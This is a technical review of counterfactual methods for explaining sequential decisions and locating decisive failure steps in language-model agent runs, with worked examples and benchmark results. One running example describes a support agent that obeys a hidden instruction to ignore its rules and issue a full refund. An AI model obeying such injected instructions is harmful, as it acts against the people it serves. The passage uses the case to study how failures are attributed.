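A program can pick an outcome by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths and drawing a random point. Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5, and under the alternative action the same point gives outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same point gives outcome 4. The order does not affect how often each outcome occurs, so data cannot show which order is right.

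The switch to outcome 3 is also odd, because the alternative action leaves outcome 2 as likely as before and makes outcome 3 less likely. Oberst and Sontag rule out such switches with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Another outcome can replace the one that occurred only if the change of action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of the one that occurred. Here the factor is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so only outcome 4 could replace outcome 2.

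Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It scores each possible next state by adding the logarithm of the state's probability to a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The state with the highest score occurs. Choosing states this way reproduces the original probabilities exactly.

To rerun an event, the investigator keeps the random numbers, substitutes the probabilities for the new action, and checks which state now has the highest score. The original numbers are unknown, but a computer can generate many sets and keep those that would have produced the recorded state. The counterfactual probability of a new state is the share of these sets that lead to it.

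When there are only two outcomes, stability determines the probability of necessity. Slowing multiplies the chance of a safe crossing by about 1.02 and the chance of a collision by 0.25. A crossing that was safe at full speed must therefore stay safe when the robot slows, which makes the probability of necessity exactly 0.75.

That is a strong assumption. If timing matters, slowing causes some collisions, because the robot meets people it would otherwise have missed. Gumbel-max would still give 0.75 when the true answer was 1. Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot distinguish their model from others that produce the same probabilities.

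Fixing the chance terms doesn't correct errors in the probabilities either. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes from the learning program. Standard estimates rated the learned treatment policy above the simulated physician's, although it was much worse. Gumbel-max reruns were just as optimistic overall, but they identified individual patients to check. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had no information about glucose.

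### The best sequence with at most *k* changes

In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez-Rodriguez use Gumbel-max to find the best way of changing at most *k* actions in a recorded sequence. They work backwards from the last step. Let h(s,r,c) be the highest expected reward obtainable from state *s* with *r* steps left and at most *c* changes still allowed. It is the larger of two quantities:

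- **Keep the recorded action:** its reward plus the expected value of h(s′,r−1,c).
- **Change the action:** the reward of the best other action plus the expected value of h(s′,r−1,c−1).

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectations use the counterfactual probabilities from the Gumbel-max model. Once no changes remain, only the recorded action is allowed.

The number of calculations grows with n²mTk, where *n* is the number of states, *m* the number of actions, *T* the number of steps and *k* the maximum number of changes. With 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and 3 changes, this comes to 16,500. Trying every sequence with at most three changes would take about 1.16 million tests.

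The method returns a policy instead of a single sequence of actions. The recorded events only partly reveal the chance terms, so the rerun can still have several outcomes, and the best later change may depend on which one occurs.

The researchers applied this to a clinical trial of therapy for depression. Of the 77 patients who received cognitive behavioural therapy, they kept the 73 who had attended at least ten sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the theme the therapist chose for the session, from a list of 11. Milder symptoms earned a higher reward.

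With three changes allowed, most patients would have done only slightly better, though the expected improvement exceeded 3% for about a fifth of patients. For one patient it was 9.5%, and the suggested changes clustered around three sessions, the first of which came as the patient's depression began to worsen. The changes would have replaced some work on thought patterns with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to take up rewarding activities. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because thought patterns are very hard to change when symptoms are severe.

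This supports the recommendation as general clinical advice. It's weaker evidence that this patient would have improved, because the psychologist judged the advice, not the rerun. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez-Rodriguez warn that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the causal model they chose.

### Continuous states

When states are continuous, one observation can reveal the chance term exactly. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez use models in which each combination of state, action and next state corresponds to only one value of the chance term. In their medical application, the next state equals a predicted value plus the product of a typical error and the chance term.

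Suppose a model predicts an organ-failure score of 8 with a typical error of 2, and the patient's actual score is 11. The chance term is (11 − 8)/2 = 1.5. The rerun keeps this term fixed, so it has only one possible result. If the model predicts 6 for another dose, with a typical error of 1, the patient would have scored 6 + 1.5 × 1 = 7.5.

This precision also comes from assuming that a patient who did worse than expected on one dose would have done worse than expected on the other, by the same number of typical errors. An allergic reaction to one drug would violate that assumption.

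Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez cite a proof that models of this general type can fit unlimited data equally well and still give different counterfactuals. They avoid this by giving each vital sign its own chance term. Models in this narrower class with the same transition probabilities produce the same result for every rerun, but fitting the data well doesn't prove that patients' bodies work this way.

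Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested the method on hospital records of 15,992 patients with sepsis. Each action, chosen every four hours, was one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. With up to three actions changed, the median improvement in the total organ-failure score was 5%, and 176 patients, about 1%, would have improved by at least 15%. They suggest that experts examine those cases more closely. The method assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and recovery, which is doubtful if doctors respond to unrecorded signs of illness.

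### Bounds over every causal model

An investigator can calculate the lowest and highest answers that any compatible causal model gives, instead of choosing one model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) does this for problems with a finite number of states.

The calculation starts with every possible rule that assigns a next state to each combination of state and action. For the robot's choice between two speeds, there are four such rules, matching the four kinds of crossing in the table above. A causal model assigns a probability to each rule, and for each speed, the probabilities of the rules that lead to a collision must add up to the known collision rate. The bounds are the smallest and largest counterfactual probabilities among the models that meet this requirement.

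Listing the rules is impossible for larger problems. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 16⁶⁴ of them, or about 10⁷⁷. Lally and colleagues prove that a short formula gives the same bounds. Let *p* be the probability of the transition that occurred and *q* the ordinary probability of the outcome in question under the other action. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

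max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p)

At the crossing, *p* is 0.02 and the probability of no collision when slowing, *q*, is 0.995. The formula again gives 0.75 to 1.

Lally and colleagues can narrow the bounds with two optional assumptions, stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the outcome that occurred cannot become less likely in the rerun than it would ordinarily be under the new action, and possible outcomes that did not occur cannot become more likely. They added this assumption because Gumbel-max sometimes shifts probabilities for no clear reason. In their example, two states were equally likely under the original action and neither occurred, so the observation is no reason to favour either of them. Yet Gumbel-max changes their probabilities under the new action from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.35 and 0.65 in the rerun.

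With both assumptions, the range for the crossing is 0.75 to 0.995 rather than 0.75 alone, because the assumptions apply stability only to the transition that occurred. Oberst and Sontag's condition also covers the crossings that ended safely.

The bounds vary greatly in width between problems, as these averages for transitions that remain possible show:

| Test problem | Width with no assumptions | Width with both assumptions | Time to compute bounds | Time for Gumbel-max |
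|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with reliable moves | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.26 s | 56 s |
| Grid with unreliable moves | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.34 s | 55 s |
| Frozen lake | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 s | 100 s |
| Aircraft | 0.19 | 0.18 | 7 s | 74 s |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 0.14 | 688 s | 2,940 s |

Computing bounds is faster than using Gumbel-max because it needs no random sampling. The assumptions narrow the bounds only a little. The causal model matters most where moves are unreliable. If the bounds are 0.65 wide, a probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.85, and the uncertainty compounds over several steps.

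Lally and colleagues then choose the policy with the best worst-case result within the bounds. On the frozen lake, its average worst-case reward was 37, compared with 3 for the policy based on Gumbel-max. Because they chose the policy for its worst case, it could not have scored lower on this measure, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on the causal model. For one sepsis patient whose treatment had ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy earned more on average than the cautious one. The cautious policy also tends to stay close to the recorded actions, where the bounds are narrowest, so it may miss changes that would have helped.

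These bounds treat the ordinary transition probabilities as known, but in later work Lally and colleagues also allow for errors in estimating them from data. Suppose the robot's true collision rate is between 1.5% and 2.5% at full speed and between 0.3% and 0.8% when slowing. The lowest possible probability of necessity is then 1 − 0.008/0.015, or about 0.47, so we can no longer be sure that slowing would probably have spared the person.

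A test on the grid with reliable moves separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Lally and colleagues estimated the reward that a better policy would have earned, which was actually 333:

| Recorded runs used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 |

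More data narrowed the range, but even perfect knowledge of the probabilities left a gap of 138, which comes entirely from not knowing the causal model.

The choice of model also affects how many decisions an investigator would call mistaken. When Lally and colleagues searched for the fewest action changes that would work under every compatible model, Gumbel-max often gave too low a number, particularly on the reliable grid and in the aircraft problem. An investigator relying on it might therefore blame one decision when changing that decision alone would not reliably have worked.

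### Simulators with recorded random numbers

If the collision happened in a simulator and its random numbers were saved, the rerun has one correct answer, because the simulator's code is the causal model and the saved numbers are the chance terms. The same is true of a language model that picks its words with a pseudo-random number generator, but Beckers points out that the answer then depends on details of the sampling program.

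Rerunning a real street collision in a simulator may not show whether slowing down would have prevented it. Suppose a simulator draws a number *u* between 0 and 1 for each crossing instead of modeling people's movements. A collision occurs at full speed if *u* is below 0.02 and when slowing if *u* is below 0.005. A second simulator uses the same rule for full speed, but a collision occurs when slowing if *u* is above 0.995. Both match the real collision rates. If *u* is 0.003, both simulators produce a collision at full speed, but slowing prevents it only in the second. Each rerun gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on the programmer's arbitrary choice of rule.

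A more detailed simulator can reduce this uncertainty. It could calculate collisions from positions, speeds and braking distances, and use random numbers only for things the robot could not affect, such as when the person set off. The investigator might then be able to recover most of the chance terms from the robot's log, but would still need to know how the person would have reacted to a slower robot.

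Reusing the simulator's random seed, the number that determines all its later draws, does not always hold chance fixed. If slowing makes the simulator draw one extra number, every later event gets a different number than before, so the pedestrian might get the one that originally went to a cyclist. Giving each person and each source of noise its own sequence of random numbers, indexed by time step, prevents this.

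## Finding the decisive step in runs by language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, such as running a command or searching the web, reads the result, and picks the next action. When an agent fails at a task, its developers want to know which decision, if changed, would have avoided the failure. This is hard to work out because runs can exceed 100 steps, the model picks its words partly at random, and several agents often share the work, each building on what the others wrote. One advantage is that developers can usually rerun the agent itself rather than a simulation.

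### Defining the decisive step

The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, experts agreed on the agent and the step responsible. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, set out the definition behind these labels. Keep the run unchanged up to step *t*, replace the action at that step with a correct one, and let the agents continue. If they now complete the task, step *t* is a decisive error. The decisive step is the earliest one:

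t* = min {t : correcting the action at step t turns failure into success}

ACTER keeps the later actions as recorded, whereas here the agents choose them afresh.

The definition doesn't limit how much of the solution a correction may contain. If a "correct" first action could contain all of it, correcting step 1 would make almost any failed run succeed. The definition also assumes that a rerun has only one possible result. An agent that completes a task in half of its attempts will often succeed on the rerun even if the correction made no difference, so one successful rerun is weak evidence that the correction mattered.

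### Judging from the transcript

In the first tests on Who&When, language-model judges read the transcript and named the decisive step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) puts their best accuracy at about 14%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lists the early results separately for the benchmark's two parts. A judge that read one step at a time named the right step in 17.8% of the 126 runs by automatically assembled teams and 6.9% of the 58 runs by a hand-built team, or 14.4% overall. Random guessing scored 19.1% and 4.2%, also 14.4% overall.

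Judges identified the responsible agent much more often than the decisive step. When they read the whole transcript at once, they named the right agent in 48% of the hand-built team's runs and the right step in 5%.

A failure often becomes visible only after the step that caused it. Shah describes a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The failure is conspicuous when the agent issues the refund, but the agent had already made the decision in the previous step.

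A transcript also shows only what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that this isn't enough to tell whether a step caused the failure or merely accompanied it. Their example is MAST, a list of 14 types of failure that includes failures to verify results, which are also frequent in successful runs.

Some newer methods use counterfactual language without rerunning the agent. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), Xia, Gao and colleagues present AgentLocate, which defines the decisive step by what correcting it would achieve but uses a language model to estimate that effect from the transcript. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, also ends with a "counterfactual verification" that consists of a model's reasoning. This suits the benchmark, whose labels also come from experts' judgement, but a high score then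 means that the method agrees with the experts, not that it has tested whether the step caused the outcome.

### Current accuracy, and why one benchmark looks easy

Methods for finding the decisive step have become more accurate since 2025. EMFA prompts a language model to trace how errors spread through a run. ReCast trains a small network on a language model's internal activations as the language model reads each step. *Who&When Pro* (2026) is a much larger successor to the original benchmark, with 12,326 failed runs. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each method identified the labelled step.

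| Method | Who&When, assembled teams | Who&When, hand-built team | Who&When Pro, text runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4 | 5.8 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole transcript | 27.4 | 18.4 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0 | 19.0 | 63.6 |
| EMFA | 50.0 | 32.8 | not tested |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | 91.4 |

The EMFA figures come from Liao and colleagues, and the other figures come from Jin and colleagues, who left out two of the runs by assembled teams. On the hand-built team's 58 runs, EMFA and ReCast differ by less than one run.

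Who&When Pro has more reliable labels than its predecessor because it records which step contains the inserted error. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts an error at one step, and keeps the run only if the run then fails. But the text runs average only 5.9 steps, so random guessing finds a quarter of the errors, and an inserted error may be recognizable by its wording.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested this with a simple classifier that scores the words of each step separately, without seeing the task or the other steps. It found the inserted error in all 311 runs by ALFAgent, which plays text games, and in 95% of those by a second system, smolagents. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read the full ALFAgent runs and scored between 56% and 59%. In one of these runs, the agent declares a book ready to put away, although an earlier step showed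 that the book wasn't there. Recognizing the mistake requires comparing the two steps, which the classifier can't do. The words the classifier relied on most included "already", "so" and "now".

In the ALFAgent runs, the agent's recorded reasoning nearly always stops right after the inserted error, which also gives away the error's location. Xu and Gao trained two small language models on the labels, and both scored almost 100%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of judges without this training fell by at most 9.

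ReCast, too, was trained on runs from Who&When Pro before it scored 91.4%. Xu and Gao did not test ReCast, but their results give reason to doubt that this score reflects an ability to trace causes. When Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on a separate collection of failures, it scored 45% and 33% on the original benchmark.

Natural errors seem harder to recognize from their wording than inserted ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both, a classifier reading one turn at a time found 66% of the inserted errors but 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The natural errors also come from different kinds of task, which may explain some of the difference.

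### Redrawing one step

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's method, tests each step by rerunning the agent. It treats the run as a structural causal model in which the language model's choice at each step is random. The basic procedure is:

1. Record everything the agent saw before each step, including its instructions, its tools and all earlier messages.
2. Choose a step and keep the actions before it as they were.
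3. Have the same model choose that action again, and let the agent continue to the end.
4. Repeat this many times and calculate how often the bad outcome occurs.
5. Compare this rate with the recorded run, with a confidence interval for the difference, and do the same for every other step.

Shah's software can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the message history or switch to another model. An advantage of redrawing from the same model is that nobody has to decide what the correct action would have been.

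Xia and colleagues object that replay gives unstable answers when several agents work together, because changing one step alters later prompts, tool results and coordination. Running the replay many times partly addresses this, because it shows how often each outcome occurs instead of relying on a single continuation. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the chosen step, because resampling an early step also resamples every later one.

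To illustrate the problem, suppose the agent in the refund case decides to refund in 60% of attempts and never reverses that decision.

| Step redrawn | Runs that still end in a refund | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | −40 points |
| Decide to refund | 60% | −40 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order appears to matter as much as the decision to refund, but only because the agent has to decide again after the lookup. Shah's point-of-commitment rule addresses this by selecting the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here it selects the decision to refund. The rule also selected the right step in a three-step synthetic test with a known answer.

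The rule selects the last step at which the agent could have avoided the outcome, which may not be the step with the worst mistake. If the agent noticed its error while issuing the refund in 2% of redraws, an analyst would probably not see this in 20 forward runs but would see it in 2,000. With 2,000 runs, the rule would select the issuing step, even though the earlier decision caused nearly all the damage. The result can therefore depend on how many runs the analyst does.

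### Steps that fail only together

Redrawing steps one at a time works poorly when a failure requires two mistakes. For example, two language-model agents might run the delivery robot. The first should sound a warning before a blind crossing, and the second should slow the robot down. Either precaution alone would prevent a collision. On this trip, neither agent takes its precaution, and the robot hits someone.

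Suppose each agent fails 30% of the time when its action is redrawn, regardless of what the other does. Redrawing only the speed cuts the collision rate from 100% to 30%, a fall of 70 points. Redrawing only the warning does the same. The two effects add up to 140 points, but redrawing both actions lowers the rate by only 91 points, to 9%.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide those 91 points between the steps. Start with both actions redrawn and restore the recorded ones in turn:

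- **Warning first:** restoring the silence raises the collision rate from 9% to 30%, and restoring the speed raises it to 100%. The warning step gets 21 points and the speed step 70.
- **Speed first:** the speed step gets 21 points and the warning step 70.

The Shapley share is the average over all orders, which here is 45.5 points for each step. Shah tested this on a synthetic case with the same structure plus an irrelevant third step. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about zero. They summed to 0.909, and the exact total was 0.91.

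This shows that the program calculates Shapley values correctly, but not that it finds the causes of failures in real runs. Shah reports no test of its accuracy on those. The number of combinations also doubles with each step, passing a million at 20 steps, so the program samples random orderings instead of trying every combination. Some combinations also make little sense. For example, if the program redraws an early action but restores a later one, the agent might refund an order it never looked up.

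### What happened when researchers reran real failures

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested real runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They had an agent based on the model Qwen3.6-27B attempt 150 software repairs eight times each. From the repairs it completed two to six times, they took 47 failed runs and restarted the agent from many points in each, averaging 331 reruns per failed run.

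For each point they estimated V(h_t), the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues after step *t*. The damage done by a step is the drop

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

and the decisive step, in their sense, is the one with the largest drop. They also located the point of no return, after which they could be confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%. Redrawing step *t* and running forward measures V(h_{t−1}), so Shah's method estimates the same curve. Shah's rule looks for the step where the chance of success runs out, which is close to the point of no return. That point came a median of six steps after the largest drop, so the two methods would often name different steps.

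In one failed repair of the plotting library Matplotlib, the success rate fell most at step 6, when a file search led the agent to the wrong class. When rerun from before that step, the agent succeeded 9 times out of 32, and when rerun from after it, the agent never succeeded. The decisive step typically came about 28% of the way through a run, and in 81% of cases the agent was only reading something at that step. The judges, by contrast, placed 31% of their labels on edits, where the agent wrote the wrong idea into the code.

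Four judges, including GPT-6 Astra, gave 188 answers about these runs, and only 7 named the decisive step. At 66% of the steps they labelled, the agent's chance of success did not drop. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. All four judges came from OpenAI, but Claude Opus 5.5 and a human annotator had a similar problem. The chance of success did not drop at 9 of the 12 tested steps that Claude labelled, or at 5 of the 10 that the human labelled.

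These results don't prove that the judges were wrong by Who&When's definition. Shen and colleagues measure how much worse an action was than the agent's usual behaviour. If an agent makes the same mistake every time it reaches a certain point, its chance of success is equally low before and after the mistake, so the measured drop is zero. Correcting the mistake could still rescue the run.

Often no single step was decisive. In 30 of the 47 failures, no step accounted for half of the total loss. Even the full procedure recovered the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time when Shen and colleagues simulated it on their measured curves.

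A developer may not need to know the exact step. Shen and colleagues also looked for the first point where starting over would raise the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points. They restarted 30 runs there, eight times each, and 39% of the new attempts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. By their calculations, restarting at the steps the judges labeled would have lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 points.

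### Checking that the restored run is the same run

These reruns all depend on restoring the agent's environment to its earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce tested whether a saved snapshot does this. They took 24 states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random and continued from each one with a fixed program instead of a language model.

The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, and the researchers restarted the process with the same random seed. But the continuation differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. This happened because the live run had already used some of its random numbers, while the restored run started the sequence over. When the researchers also saved the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched at both failure rates. Rebuilding a state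 by replaying the run from its beginning also worked.

A common check, comparing copies restored from the same snapshot, would have missed the problem. The five copies agreed in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore call for a replay certificate, a measured rate at which restored states behave like the live run when nothing is changed.

An exact match matters less to an analyst who is only comparing outcome rates, as Shah does. Restoring a snapshot 100 times with the same seed can still be misleading, because the tools draw the same sequence of random numbers each time. The final grade never changed in the Salesforce test, but the program in that test simply retried failed calls. Nobody yet knows how often such differences would change the outcome if a language model made the decisions.

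Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on another company's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to one such service with the same seed, none of the four comparable answers matched, whereas all 34 matched on servers they controlled.

### Dividing responsibility among several agents

Who&When assigns the whole failure to the agent that acted at the decisive step. Other accounts divide the responsibility, and they can give different results even when the facts are not in dispute.

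In Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal theory of actual causality, an event can count as a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome, either by itself or after some other things had been changed. Hana Chockler and Halpern used this to define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing the event would change the outcome. If changing one agent's action alone would have prevented the failure, *k* is 0 and the agent's responsibility is 1.

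The table applies five accounts to the robot's two agents. In the first case, as before, the collision would not have happened unless both agents failed. In the second, either failure would have been enough to cause the collision, because the person needed both the warning and the slower speed to avoid it. The warning agent acts first in both cases.

| Account | Both failures needed | Either failure enough |
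|---|---|---|
| Who&When's decisive step | Warning agent | Warning agent in 70% of reruns, otherwise nobody |
| Point of commitment | Speed agent | Warning agent |
| Share of the drop in success | Warning 23%, speed 77% | Warning 100% |
| Shapley share | 45.5 points each | 24.5 points each |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | ½ each |

The first three accounts depend on who acted first. In the first case, Who&When picks the warning agent because it looks for the earliest correction that would have been sufficient, while the point-of-commitment rule picks the speed agent because it looks for the last chance to prevent the failure. Shapley shares and degrees of responsibility treat the two agents alike. These measures seem fairer for assigning blame, but a developer who wants to know when to interrupt a run would learn more from the drop in success.

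Real agents also react to each other. If the speed agent slows down whenever it hears a warning, it makes little sense to imagine a warning while keeping the speed unchanged. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) address this in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. These processes model several agents acting on the same environment, each seeing only part of it. They argue that well-known definitions of actual causality can pick out counter-intuitive causes in such settings, and they propose one that accounts for how agents' actions depend on each other. They also warn that an agent may be able to manipulate its own degree of responsibility.

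### What to record before naming a step

Someone else can check a claim about the decisive step only if the analyst has recorded how the reruns worked. The record should include:

- **The test for failure.** Shah prefers a fixed rule, such as whether the agent issued a refund, because a language model that grades outcomes adds errors of its own.
- **The agent's usual success rate.** If the agent almost never completes the task, redrawing its steps can't show where this run went wrong.
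- **The model and its inputs.** These include the exact version, the sampling settings, and all messages and tool results before each step.
- **What the reruns changed.** The analyst should say whether they corrected an action or redrew it, and what happened to later steps.
- **The number of steps allowed.** Shen and colleagues gave each rerun only the steps remaining from a limit of 100. When they repeated ten analyses with the full 100, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only six.
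- **The replay check.** Shen and colleagues could not reproduce 24 of the 94 runs they tried, and they excluded those. The remaining runs may not be typical.
- **The number of reruns at each point.** With 32 reruns, an estimated success rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so small drops are easy to confuse with noise.
- **The account of responsibility.** As the robot's two agents show, this choice alone can change who gets the blame.

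If the chance of success declines gradually, the analyst can report the curve and the point of no return instead of naming one step.

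## Comparing two actions objective by objective

After finding the decision that led to a bad outcome, an investigator still needs to know why the agent made it. An agent that gives each action a single score can report only that the chosen action scored higher, as with Hayes and colleagues' household robot and the vase. Reward decomposition keeps a separate value for each objective, so the investigator can see what each one contributed. Of the ten works Saulières found that explain an action by the rewards the agent expects from it, eight use reward decomposition.

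### One value per objective

The designers first label every reward with its objective *c*, such as time or collisions. The agent then learns a component value Q_c(s,a) for each objective, which is an action value that counts only rewards of that type. The overall reward is the sum of the types, so the action value is a sum too:

Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. In 2018, Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, used the components to compare two actions. Their reward difference explanation subtracts one action's values from the other's:

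Δ_c(s,a₁,a₂) = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

A positive difference is a reason to prefer a₁, and a negative one is a reason to prefer a₂. For the delivery robot, the values are the costs at the blind crossing with a minus sign:

| Objective | Keep speed | Slow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Collisions | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| **Total** | **−4** | **−5** | **+1** |

Keeping speed scored one point higher because the four seconds saved outweighed the added risk of a collision. The −3 for collision risk comes from multiplying the robot's estimate of the added risk, 1.5 percentage points, by the designers' weight of 200.

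### The shortest sufficient explanation

A long list of differences is hard to read. Erwig and colleagues tried their method on a game in which an agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random. The game had nine reward types, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. In one position, the agent moved right rather than up. The disadvantages of moving right added up to 0.20, but its advantages for three of the fruits added up to 0.22, so those three were enough to explain the choice.

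A year later, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, extended this idea into a minimal sufficient explanation with two parts:

- **MSX⁺** is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds *d*, the sum of all the disadvantages.
- **MSX⁻** is the smallest set of disadvantages whose sum exceeds *v*, the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member. It shows why the explanation needs every advantage in MSX⁺.

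If several sets are equally small, the one with the largest sum takes priority. A program can find each set by adding differences, starting with the largest, until the sum is big enough.

Suppose a delivery robot with five objectives cuts through a car park instead of staying on the pavement. The differences are:

| Objective | Advantage of the car park |
|---|---|
| Time | +6 |
| Battery | +3 |
| Noise | +0.5 |
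| Collisions | −6.5 |
| Tyre wear | −0.5 |

The disadvantages add up to d = 7. Time alone is not enough to outweigh them, but time and battery together give 9, so MSX⁺ is {+6, +3}. Leaving out the smaller of these gives v = 6. The collision risk alone exceeds 6, so MSX⁻ is {−6.5}. The savings in time and battery together outweighed all the disadvantages of the car park, but the time saved alone would not have outweighed the collision risk.

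At the blind crossing, the minimal explanation contains both objectives, so it is no shorter than the full comparison. In the fruit game, a single advantage was enough for the vast majority of pairs of actions. Erwig and colleagues note that an earlier method needed longer explanations because it had to show that an action was better than all its alternatives at once.

The length of an explanation also depends on how the designers divide the reward. If they had recorded driving time and waiting time separately, at +3 each, the explanation for the car park would need three advantages instead of two.

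### Large components and decisive ones

The largest component may not have decided the choice. Suppose the robot chooses another route that scores 6 better than the alternative on time and 5 better on battery, but 4 worse on collisions. MSX⁺ contains only time, because 6 outweighs 4. But if both routes took equally long, the robot would still choose the same one, because the battery advantage of 5 also outweighs 4. The time saved was sufficient for the choice but not necessary. In the car park example, by contrast, removing either the time or the battery advantage would reverse the preference.

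A simple check is to remove each component in turn and see whether the agent's choice changes. The check should include every available action. If the blind-crossing robot ignored time, it would stop and look, because stopping has the lowest collision risk. Someone who compared only keeping speed and slowing down would miss this.

Removing a component from the existing values doesn't show how the agent would have behaved if it had been trained differently. That requires retraining, which *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) does for recurring patterns of behaviour. It sorts stretches of an agent's behaviour into clusters, trains new policies without particular clusters, and measures how far the new policies' actions and rewards differ from the original's. This tests a pattern's influence directly but takes extra training runs.

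A small component can mislead as well. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. The agent gained 100 points for a safe landing and lost 100 for a crash. To guide its learning, it also received extra "shaping" rewards for things like approaching the landing pad and keeping its speed down. Near the pad, the minimal explanations consisted almost entirely of shaping rewards. The researchers concluded that the shaping rewards governed the agent's decisions and that the rewards for landing and crashing hardly mattered.

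This pattern may also arise because a reward difference measures the effect of changing one action and then letting the trained agent continue. A competent agent can recover from one badly timed engine burst, so the crash component would barely differ between two actions even if the agent had learned its whole policy to avoid crashing. A small difference in the safety component shows that safety did not distinguish these two actions, but it doesn't show that the agent gave safety little weight.

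### How an agent learns the components

After each step, the agent moves the component value Q_c(s,a) towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′,a′)

This is the reward of type *c* that it just received plus the discounted value of a next action a′ in the new state s′. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three methods that differ in their choice of a′:

| Method | Next action used in the update | Policy that the components describe |
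|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best one for that objective alone | A different one for each objective |
| drSARSA | The one the agent takes in training, sometimes at random | The training policy |
| drQ | The one with the highest total value | The policy without random actions |

HRA can give both bad explanations and bad decisions. In one test, an HRA agent moved around a grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where reaching the treasure ended the episode. From the square directly below the treasure, the agent kept moving right into a wall until time ran out. Its gold values were calculated as if it would go for the gold next, and its treasure values as if it would go for the treasure next. Moving right therefore seemed to keep both rewards available, while moving up would have ended the episode without the gold. The mistake was visible in the separate values, which included a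 reward for gold that the agent never went to collect.

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that every component in drQ converges to its correct value under the best policy. The proof applies when the agent stores each value in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and reduces the size of its updates at a suitable rate. It doesn't cover neural networks, but a network version of drQ ended with almost no error on the grid, which was small enough to calculate the correct values. The network version of drSARSA did equally well, although its components describe a slightly different policy.

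Separate values also make some errors easy to spot. When the researchers trained HRA on the spacecraft, it predicted large positive values for penalties that can never be positive, such as the one for high speed. They traced this to Adam, a common method for adjusting a network's parameters. Adam had produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them.

### Values that assume a particular future

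Even a correct component value describes one action followed by the agent's usual policy. Suppose the delivery robot can take a back lane that is 25 seconds shorter than the main road but has four more blind crossings. The comparison depends on what the robot would do at those crossings:

| Robot's policy at blind crossings | Time | Collisions | Net advantage of the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
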